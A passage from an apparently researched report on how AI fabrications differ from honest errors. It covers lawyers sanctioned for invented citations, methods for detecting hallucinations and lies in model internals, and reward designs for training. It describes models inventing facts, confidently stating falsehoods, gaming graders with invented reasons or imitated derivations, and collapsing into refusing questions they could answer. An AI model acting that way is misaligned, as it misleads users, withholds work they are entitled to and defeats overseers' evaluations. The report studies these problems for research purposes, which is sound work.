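Courts have far more experience with lawyers who use AI to write arguments and then cite cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains the best-known public database of court decisions about such invented material. It held more than 700 decisions by the end of 2025, many of them involving people who represented themselves.

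A lawyer who signs a US federal court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. Citing an invented case without looking it up breaches this duty, even if the lawyer sincerely believed the case was real. Five decisions show how a sincere mistake can still affect the penalty, as it can in research misconduct.

| Case | What happened | Result |
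|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Lawyers cited cases invented by ChatGPT, then defended them and supplied fake copies of the judgments | Finding of bad faith and a $5,000 fine |
| *United States v. Cohen* (New York, 2024) | A lawyer filed three cases that his client had obtained from Google's Bard, without checking them | Negligence but no bad faith, and no penalty |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | Eight of nine cited cases did not exist, and the lawyers admitted it | Fines of $3,000 for the lawyer who drafted the document and $1,000 each for two who signed it |
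| *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (London, 2025) | A solicitor relied on his client's research, in which 18 of 45 cases did not exist | Referral to his regulator, but no grounds for contempt proceedings |
| *Ayinde v Haringey* (London, 2025) | A barrister cited five invented cases and gave an explanation that the court did not accept | Grounds for contempt proceedings, which the court chose not to start, and referral to her regulator |

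In *Mata*, the judge wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when their opponents first questioned the citations. Until then they could claim to have trusted ChatGPT, but afterwards they had a specific reason to doubt the cases. One of them also lied to the court about being on holiday. Starbuck's letters to Google would also matter because it is much harder to plead ignorance after a warning.

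The fines do not consistently rise with the degree of fault. The dishonest lawyers in *Mata* paid $5,000 in total, as did the three in *Wadsworth* who admitted their mistakes. The judges' findings differ more clearly. Carelessness alone led to a modest fine, a referral or no penalty, while concealment led to a finding of bad faith or the possibility of contempt.

Lawyers face a stricter standard than OpenAI did in *Walters*. OpenAI was not negligent merely because it knew ChatGPT sometimes invents things, but a lawyer who knows this and files its citations without checking them is plainly at fault. The difference is reasonable because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, while OpenAI had no comparable way to check every answer before a user read it.

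## Whether sampling and model internals can tell the two apart

An AI company could check every answer before a user reads it if software could recognise a fabrication without looking up the fact. Researchers have tried two main methods. In one, called sampling, they ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. In the other, they examine the model's activations, the numbers its network calculates as it processes text.

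### Asking the same question ten times

If a model has no information about a bridge, nothing favors one opening date over another, so it may give a different date each time it is asked. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a test on this idea. They look for "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to choose each word. In one example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

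Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The test compares meanings instead:

1. The researchers ask the model the question ten times.
2. Another language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. A formula turns the groups into a single number, the semantic entropy.

In its simplest form, the formula is

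semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of the answers in a group and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. The table applies it to ten answers about the bridge.

| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy, in nats |
|---|---|
| All ten have the same meaning | 0 |
| Nine agree and one differs | 0.33 |
| Groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |

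In the third row, the four groups contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, its answers had an entropy of 1.10 nats, the highest possible for three answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on six models with up to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and simple arithmetic. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached 0.691, and a probe trained on the models' activations reached 0.687. The probe did even worse on kinds of question missing from its training examples, while semantic entropy needs no training examples.

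These models are now old, and with an AUROC of 0.790, a cautious developer would still have to withhold many right answers, as Yona and colleagues' simulation showed. But the method is probably better at finding confabulations than this figure suggests, because the figure also counts consistent errors, which the method cannot detect.

To apply the method to long answers, the researchers split short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy again worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But each claim required several more calls to the model, which would be expensive for a company with millions of users.

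### What agreement between answers leaves open

Some researchers use "fabrication" to mean confabulation in short answers, according to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Fabrication and confabulation overlap, but sampling would misclassify several of the answers about the bridge.

It does well with C and D. A system with nothing to go on would probably give many different dates, so both answers would have high entropy, even though D happens to be right. This is an advantage over any test that checks only the facts, which would pass D.

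B would probably be a false alarm. A system that estimates the date from similar bridges might answer 1930, 1931 and 1933 on different attempts. Those answers would have high entropy even though the system had grounds for an estimate and said it was estimating. The method can also flag a correct answer if its level of detail varies. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

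Low entropy is harder to interpret. A system will answer 1931 every time if it reads the misprinted archive page, learned the wrong year in training, has settled on an invented date, or lies consistently. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover errors learned from bad data, lies told for a reward or systematic failures of reasoning, which they think need separate methods. Sampling can therefore give some evidence that an answer lacked grounds, but agreement among samples doesn't show that the answer had any.

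### Errors that follow a learned association

Researchers can look for grounds more directly by altering the model's calculations and seeing whether the answer changes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to sort wrong answers into two kinds.

Cheang and colleagues use "hallucination" for any plausible but factually wrong output, and they distinguish two kinds. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is producing an associated hallucination. The claim is false, but it draws on a real association, since his name often appears near "Chicago" in the text that models learn from. If a model says that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has probably learned no such association, and they call the error an unassociated hallucination.

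To sort the errors, they turned facts from the database Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had each model complete them. They then reran each sentence the model got wrong, this time blocking attention from the subject's name. Attention carries information from earlier words to the point where the model produces the next one, so blocking it shows how much the answer depended on the name.

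The researchers measured the effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the next-word probabilities stay the same and rises as they change. They classed an error as associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
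| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up about 16% of LLaMA's errors, but they were more common for famous subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. Among the subjects with the most views, the figures were 14% and 34%. For someone who asks mostly about famous subjects, associated hallucinations would therefore make up more than 16% of the errors.

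Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Some of this similarity comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers used attention to define the groups. But associated errors and correct answers also responded in similar ways when the researchers corrupted the model's internal representation of the name or, separately, its representation at the end of the sentence.

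They then tested how well several detectors could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the sentence | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations for the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
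| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

In the last row, a detector that used only the subject's popularity, and nothing from the model, found unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Detectors that score well on this task may therefore be doing little more than recognising obscure subjects. On associated errors, popularity and the answer's probability were useless, and the best probe was only moderately better than chance. Methods that compare repeated answers also did poorly on these errors.

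The same difference appeared when the researchers trained LLaMA to refuse. In one experiment, they trained it to replace 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and keep 1,000 correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

The drawback of the 82% result is that the model also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case refusing was an improvement, but the experiment can't show how many.

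### Does an associated error have grounds?

Cheang and colleagues describe unassociated hallucinations as lacking "parametric grounding", meaning nothing in the model's parameters supports them. This sounds very close to fabrication, and in the Brenda Johnston case it probably is fabrication. If the two categories matched exactly, probes could already distinguish many fabrications from correct answers.

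The match is weaker for associated errors. Obama's connection with Chicago is some evidence that he was born there, since many people live in the city of their birth. It might support "possibly Chicago" but not a flat statement, so the flat statement is an overclaim rather than a fabrication. Other associations give no useful support. If a model links a physicist with a famous experiment only because both appear in the same textbooks, saying that she carried it out would be a fabrication, even though the association is strong.

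The test also measures whether an answer depends on the name, which is different from whether the name is good evidence for it. A model might guess a person's birthplace from the sound of their surname, which is very poor evidence. Blocking the name would still change the answer, so the error could count as associated.

Two details of the sorting weaken the match further. Some correct answers must fall below the average that the researchers use as their threshold, so an "unassociated" error can depend on the name as much as some correct answers do. The researchers also put every correct answer in one group without checking what it depended on, so answer D, the lucky date, would be grouped with dates that the model had learned. A better test of grounds would sort the correct answers as well as the errors.

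The experiment doesn't cover answer A either, because the models had no documents to read. Changing the date on the page is still the better test for that case.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

The 2024 study by Simhi and colleagues sorted errors by whether the model knew the answer, which the researchers judged from six earlier attempts at each question. When they put questions whose answers a model knew into new prompts, the three models answered 4% to 24% of them wrongly. Error rates were highest when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions.

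Harmless changes to a prompt could also cause errors. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt included an added instruction to be truthful and accurate.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to separate correct answers, errors on known questions and errors on unknown ones. On the trivia questions, the classifier was right about 50% of the time with the milder prompts and 60% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained wrong answers, compared with 33% for random guessing. The activations therefore carry some information about the kind of error, but far too little to decide whether a single answer was an honest mistake.

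Six right answers are only indirect evidence that a model knows something. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked their labels by steering, or changing a model's activations while it answers. They calculated the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, then added it to the parts of the network that best distinguished the two. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the right answer is already available to the model. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on trivia questions labeled known, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions labeled unknown. This supports the labels, though most errors on known questions remained.

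When two models both knew the answers, they seldom got the same questions wrong after a change of prompt. A developer would therefore need to train a detector on errors from its own model, and perhaps retrain it for each new version.

Simhi and colleagues call errors on questions whose answers the model knows "dishonest", borrowing from Evans and colleagues' distinction between stating falsehoods and contradicting one's beliefs. The term is too strong for the Greenland answer, because nothing in the prompt rewarded a false answer and the model had nothing obvious to gain from one.

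### Certain and wrong

A company might hope that errors of this kind at least come with visible doubt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that many do not. They again chose questions that a model could answer, put them into new prompts and measured its certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment;
- the gap between that probability and the next highest;
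- the semantic entropy of repeated answers.

For each measure, they set a threshold to minimize wrong answers that counted as certain and right answers that counted as uncertain. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

These errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. The researchers asked the same questions in two settings, one imitating a child with a school project and the other describing two students taking a test. When certainty was measured by answer probability, Llama's high-certainty errors on trivia questions overlapped by 27% between the two settings, compared with less than 4% for random samples of errors of the same size.

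Further training for conversation made Mistral more certain of its errors. The basic model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its errors, while the instruction-trained version assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its own. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more so. Both Gemma models are small by current standards, so this comparison is weak evidence about the leading models.

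A wrong answer that a model gives confidently every time looks to an evaluator like an honest error based on something the model learned. Only the model's correct answers to other versions of the question show that it had better information available.

### Right answers that the model does not give

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for that better information inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can try to decode a possible answer from the middle layers before the model produces one. Ruscio and Thompson asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions and examined those where the model got the first word or word fragment wrong.

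The right answer counted as readable if a decoder scored it higher than every wrong answer in a set of up to eight of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. With a trained probe, the right answer was readable in 27% to 31% of the failures. With a control probe trained on random labels, it was readable in 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance against eight wrong answers. The trained probe therefore did better than chance but still missed the right answer in most of the failures.

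The decoding method strongly affected which answers seemed to be present. Three decoders gave broadly similar rates, but all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. Ruscio and Thompson therefore warn against treating a decoded answer as something the model believes.

The researchers also increased the internal support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's own successes. This made the correct first word or word fragment the model's top choice in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never did. The complete answer was right in only 30% to 38% of failures. The experiment identifies a late step at which the right answer can end up ranked below another, but the change can't serve as a remedy because the researchers had to know the right answer to make it.

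Another experiment shows how much the wording matters. It used pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, only one of which got the right answer. Copying activations from the successful run into the later layers of the failed one recovered the first word or word fragment of the right answer in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying activations from a different question did so in at most 12%. Each model had only 18 to 45 pairs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

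The paper's history is a reason for caution about work of this kind. In an earlier version, Ruscio and Thompson mistakenly processed the models' final activations twice. They corrected this, changed other parts of the method and withdrew their conclusion that models fall into two groups with different causes of failure. They also ran the new method on five more models with up to 14 billion parameters, and boosting the right answer worked less well in most of the smaller ones.

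### How a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

A model that doesn't have an answer can decline to give one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines. They built a partial copy of the model from 30 million "features", components that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and diagrammed how the features affected one another. They then tested the diagrams by changing features in the original model.

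When the researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it completed it with "pickleball." In a chat, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. Michael Jordan's name activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "basketball."

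The mechanism failed when the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This was a fabrication, since Karpathy's work on neural networks is no basis for naming him as an author of that paper. Yet the model's own check had partly classified the question as answerable. Like the detector based on Wikipedia page views, the check measured how familiar the person was, but the user needed it to measure whether the model had information about a paper.

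Independent work supports the main idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activation that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. In steering experiments, they could make a model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

The explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and Lindsey and colleagues often had to make much larger changes than would occur naturally. They say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are the successes. Those examples show that the mechanism exists in one model from 2024, but not how many of the model's fabrications it causes.

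### Detecting errors, missing grounds and lies

These experiments test for different things, although researchers often describe them all as detecting hallucinations or what a model "knows". The table illustrates three detection tasks with the answers about the bridge, including answer F, which gives an invented date with a hedge.

| What the detector should find | What its examples have to record | Answers it should flag |
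|---|---|---|
| False claims | Whether the claim matches the facts | A, B, C, E and F |
| Claims without grounds | What the answer depended on | C, D, E and F |
| Deceptive claims | What the system believed and whether it aimed to mislead | E, if it was a lie |

A detector can succeed at one task and fail at another. For example, blaming a system for every false answer would punish A, while looking only for lies would probably miss C.

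Titles can add to the confusion. Azaria and Mitchell called a 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but Cheang and colleagues list its method among those that train a classifier on correct and incorrect responses. Such a classifier learns to recognise errors, and its training doesn't take into account whether the speaker believed the false statement.

A lie detector needs to be trained and tested on honest mistakes as well as lies. If every false statement in its training data is a lie and every true one is sincere, it can score perfectly by detecting falsehood alone. MASK could supply honest mistakes, because it separates them from lies by comparing answers given with and without pressure. An evaluator should also include truthful answers given under pressure, or the detector might learn to recognise the pressure instead of the lies.

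Finding the right answer inside a model is not enough to show that it lied when it gave a wrong one. Suppose a detector used Ruscio and Thompson's trained probe and flagged a model as deceptive whenever the right answer was readable in its middle layers but it gave another. It would have flagged 27% to 31% of ordinary failures, although the prompts gave the models no reason to deceive. Even allowing for chance matches, that is far too many false accusations.

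Even if an evaluator found 1932 in the system's activations, answer E could still be a slip like the one that replaced a polar bear with an Arctic fox. To support an accusation, the evaluator would want to know whether the false answer served some purpose and whether the system stopped giving it once that purpose was removed.

### A signal of truth or a signal of recall?

Researchers disagree about what probes detect when they separate right answers from wrong ones. The optimistic view is that a model represents whether a statement is true and a good enough probe could detect this on any subject. Cheang and colleagues argue that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has learned. Since people recall false things as well as true ones, a signal of recall would be a much less reliable guide to truth.

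Their own results are the best evidence for the recall view. The probes' AUROC was over 0.9 on unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones, and it should have been about the same on both if the probes had found a general signal of truth. The recall view would also explain why page views worked as a detector and why a familiar name suppressed Claude's refusal. It would also fit the poor performance of Farquhar and colleagues' probe on unfamiliar kinds of question, since a general signal of truth should have worked there too.

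There is also evidence that model internals reflect more than recall. An AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors is low but above chance, and neither the answer's probability nor the subject's popularity explains it. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish right answers from errors on questions that the model could answer, so missing knowledge could not account for the difference. Probes trained with one style of prompt worked almost as well with others. This is encouraging, but the questions came from the same collection of trivia, and a general signal would have to work on new subjects too.

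A probe may also read a model's internal state too early to find useful information. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo change one fact in each of a large set of true sentences, then asked it to identify the false ones. It identified 21.9% of them when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it first reasoned step by step. About one in six of the sentences it flagged after reasoning was true. The model is old and the errors were artificial, but the improvement suggests some useful information becomes available only as a model works through a claim. Cheang and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so their results may underestimate what a detector could find in current ones.

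The question also remains open because of the size of the models tested. Cheang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Ruscio and Thompson used models with up to 14 billion. Larger models might represent truth more clearly, but they might also form more misleading associations because they have learned more about more subjects. The high-certainty errors of Gemma-2-27B are slight evidence against assuming that size will solve the problem.

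On present evidence, the recall view is the better account of what simple probes detect in small models, but the evidence is much weaker for extending it to every possible probe. Researchers could test that broader claim by training a probe on one set of subjects and trying it on another, using only famous people and places so that the probe can't rely on differences in popularity. If it could still separate true answers from associated errors, it would be detecting more than recall.

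Even a perfect probe could at best show what the model's information supports. An internal detector might one day catch C and D before a user reads them, but someone has to check a second source to catch A.

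## Whether training should treat the two differently

If developers could tell fabrications from honest errors during training, they could penalise the fabrications more heavily. Most relevant experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on what else the model could have answered and how those answers would have scored.

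### Three rewards for the same answers

Suppose a model asked about the bridge gives the right date, a wrong date or "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a right-or-wrong reward with a three-valued one that treats declining as neutral. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence with every answer and used the reward

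*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score.

| Response | Right-or-wrong | Three-valued | Correctness plus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 | 1 | 0.99 at 90% confidence |
| Wrong date | −1 | −1 | −0.81 at 90% confidence, −0.01 at 10% |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | Not an option, but any answer at 0% confidence scores 0 |

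The three-valued reward is the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with a threshold of 50%, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above that confidence. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold stays the same however hard the questions are.

With the Brier term, a model that reports its true chance of being right, *p*, scores *p*² on average. If that chance is 20%, it averages 0.04 by reporting 20% and −0.6 by claiming certainty. The model always does best by giving its most likely answer with an accurate percentage.

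None of the three rewards distinguishes honest error from invention. A model that repeats the misprint scores the same as one that invents a date if both state 90% confidence. The Brier reward also barely penalizes an invented date given at 10% confidence, much as answer F is excusable under the confidence view.

### The case for a lighter penalty on honest errors

The main argument for unequal penalties is that a model needs better sources to correct honest errors and more restraint to avoid inventions. Training to refuse also seems to work better on inventions. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model refused in 82% of new cases where the error had no learned association behind it, but in only 33% of cases where it did.

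Equal penalties could teach a model to ignore good evidence. Suppose it reads the misprinted page and writes eight answers, of which seven say 1931 and one says "I don't know". The three-valued reward gives each 1931 answer a score of −1 and "I don't know" a score of 0, so training makes the model more likely to disregard the page. This would do little harm if nearly all the pages were accurate, because following them would usually earn a point. It would matter more in a training set with many outdated documents or many mistakes in the answer key.

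### Why leniency may reward looking careful

The grader usually sees only the answer, so it may excuse an invention that looks like an honest error. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a developer keeps the penalty of 1 for inventions but reduces it to 0.3 for errors that seem to have grounds. A model that knows nothing about a bridge is asked which of three equally likely types it is. If the model guesses without giving a reason, it loses 0.33 points on average. If it adds an invented reason that the grader accepts, the same guess gains 0.13 on average, which is more than the zero it would get for admitting ignorance.

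"I don't know" would still score best when the question asks for an exact date, because a guess is almost always wrong. The danger is greatest when there are few possible answers.

A grader that could always recognise real grounds would remove the incentive to invent reasons. But the lighter penalty for honest errors would also lower the confidence at which answering is worthwhile from 50% to 23%, so the model would learn to answer on weak evidence. Since an overclaim is not an honest error, the developer would also have to require wording that fits the evidence.

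Some evidence suggests that graders can reward output for how it looks. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without data on which works existed. 86% of the time, it preferred the output of models that had gone through further training, mainly because they cited more. He did not vary the reward during training, so could not show that rewards had caused the models to invent citations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same risk for reasoning. A real derivation and an imitation of one can earn equal reward, and training may then favor whichever is easier to produce.

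Excusing errors because the model believed them would have a further drawback, since it would encourage strategic delusion.

### What the three-valued reward achieved

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved web pages. The last two rows of the table show the effect of changing the reward for declining to answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
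|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Same, but declining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Same, but declining costs 0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-valued reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Across four sets of questions, accuracy dropped more, by 7.8 points on average, but errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. Gains were smaller for bigger models that made fewer errors to begin with.

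The researchers also tried a reward that depended on whether a question was within the model's knowledge. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, classed the question as beyond the model's knowledge. On those questions, declining earned a point and any answer lost one. This comes close to a special penalty for answering without grounds, but the error rate on CRAG was 21.9%, compared with 19.4% for the plain three-valued reward. Wei and colleagues suspect that the labels went out of date during training.

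Rewarding good reasoning did no better. Adding points for it raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered the error rate only from 19.4% to 19.1%.

The grader's quality mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the model declined nearly every question and got almost nothing right. A fixed rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so the model may have learned that answering was rarely rewarded.

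### How penalties can teach a model to refuse everything

A similar collapse can happen when the grading is accurate. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-valued reward can make a model decline to answer so often early in training that it never recovers. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a collapse. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on easy and hard questions mixed so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer an easy question fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

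Training of this kind normally includes a term that pulls the model back towards its original behavior. Che and colleagues show that this pull and the reward signal are both multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so once a model has nearly stopped answering, neither does much to help it start again. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps, though the researchers ran this test only once.

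This is good evidence that penalising errors can cause blanket refusal, but weaker evidence for penalising honest errors less than fabrications. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the pressure to refuse came from questions it usually got wrong. Many of its errors on those questions were probably fabrications, which would still receive the full penalty.

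Che and colleagues also found a problem that could cancel the effect of unequal penalties. A common algorithm rescales the scores in each group of answers by how much they vary. If seven of eight answers are refusals and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer gets a rescaled score of about −2.65 whether its original penalty was 1 or 0.3. Two different penalties could therefore have the same effect where the model mostly refuses.

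Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse with a penalty of 1 and documents that often contained the answer, so even the untrained model scored slightly above zero on average. Che and colleagues also had the model choose between answering and refusing with a single designated first word, and they did not test refusals in free wording.

Other researchers adjust the reward for declining to the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR*, the reward is 1 when all the model's attempts fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a similar reward for models that search the web, and also changes it when the model refuses too much or too little. These designs reward refusing less on questions the model can answer, but they don't distinguish between kinds of error. A model that repeats the same misprint on every attempt fails every time, so it would earn as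 much for declining as one that invents a new date each time.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question and report its confidence, then withholding doubtful answers only once the model is in use. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs, but removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions. A model could therefore score well by noticing that evidence was missing.

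| Reward | Right | Wrong | Calibration error | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 37.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 37.9% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term made the model's confidence far more accurate but did not reduce its errors. Neither model declined any questions, so the benefit depends on users reading the confidence percentages or a product hiding low-confidence answers. Confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, so hiding enough answers to remove most errors would also hide many right ones. On other subjects, the model was still often overconfident.

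Its responses also grew from an average of 92 tokens (word fragments) to 249 because it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error rose only to 0.09.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than Damani and colleagues did. Because the average reward is *p*², a model with almost no chance of answering a question correctly gains almost nothing from a small improvement.

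This reward has an advantage over a special exemption for honest errors. As under the penalty rule, a rare misprint hardly affects the total of a model that relies on good pages, and the grader never has to decide which errors had grounds. But the reward only teaches the model to attach a low percentage to invented dates, not to stop inventing them.

### Training a model to confess

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a confession of anything it had done wrong, and rewarded the honesty of the confession separately from the answer. In principle, this removes the incentive to hide a fault, because admitting it doesn't lower the score for the answer.

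According to Yona and colleagues, models could learn to confess intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. They explain that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. For example, if nothing in the network marks the date "14 May 1931" as invented, the model can sincerely report that it made no error.

This would also explain why OpenAI had more success training gpt-5-thinking to admit that it could not complete impossible tasks. A missing image or a broken tool leaves a sign in the text the model reads, but a missing memory may not. This explanation may be too strong, though, because repeated sampling exposes many invented answers, so a model should often have some usable information about them. A confession reward might work better if the model could first compare several of its own answers.

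### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

The usual remedy for an honest error is better information, but adding it through further training, or fine-tuning, can cause more errors. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and questions drawn from Wikidata. They asked the model each question many times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of question-and-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts.

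The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they got worse at answering other questions, roughly in proportion to how many they had learned. The researchers trained one copy only on unknown facts. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, this copy was right 95.6% of the time when they stopped training early, but only 55.8% when they continued until it had learned all of them.

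All the facts in the training set were true, but the unknown ones were like answer D, a correct date that nothing in the model's weights supports. Practising such answers may teach the model to make specific claims without grounds. Gekhman and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model had grounds for them, so they could not say how many of the new errors were inventions.

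Stopping training early limited the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts, which did not reduce accuracy. Training only on facts the model always recalled gave worse results than training on facts it recalled some of the time.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later findings that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. Newly learned answers also become more likely in contexts where they are irrelevant.

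Because models imitate the answers they are trained on, another remedy is to replace the answers to questions they don't know with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues compared this with training on the correct answers, using Llama without supplied documents. Training on the correct answers raised the model's average error rate from 53.1% to 75.2%. Training it to answer "I don't know" to questions it had never got right gave an error rate of 33.5%, but the share of right answers fell from 32.1% to 19.9%.

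A developer who wants to correct honest errors has reason to supply the facts through search or during pretraining, because adding them in a short round of fine-tuning could replace some honest errors with fabrications.

### Rewarding claims that have evidence

A developer can also directly reward a model for having grounds for its claims, instead of reducing a penalty. In the clearest test of this, which comes from a working customer-support system, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about a company's referral programme. Their paper, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describes using human operators' past replies for training. About a quarter of the claims in those replies lacked full support in the model's documents and tools, often because the operators had seen customer records that the model could not open. A model that copied the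 replies would have learned to state things it couldn't check.

The core of their reward is

*p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*),

where *p* is the share of the model's claims that the evidence it retrieved supports, and *c* is the share of the operator's verifiable claims that it covers, with an adjustment for whether it met the customer's need. A fully supported answer that covers everything scores 1. If half its claims lack support, it scores 0.5, and if every claim has support but none is what the operator said, it scores 0.3. Smaller terms reward searching and penalise breaches of the company's rules.

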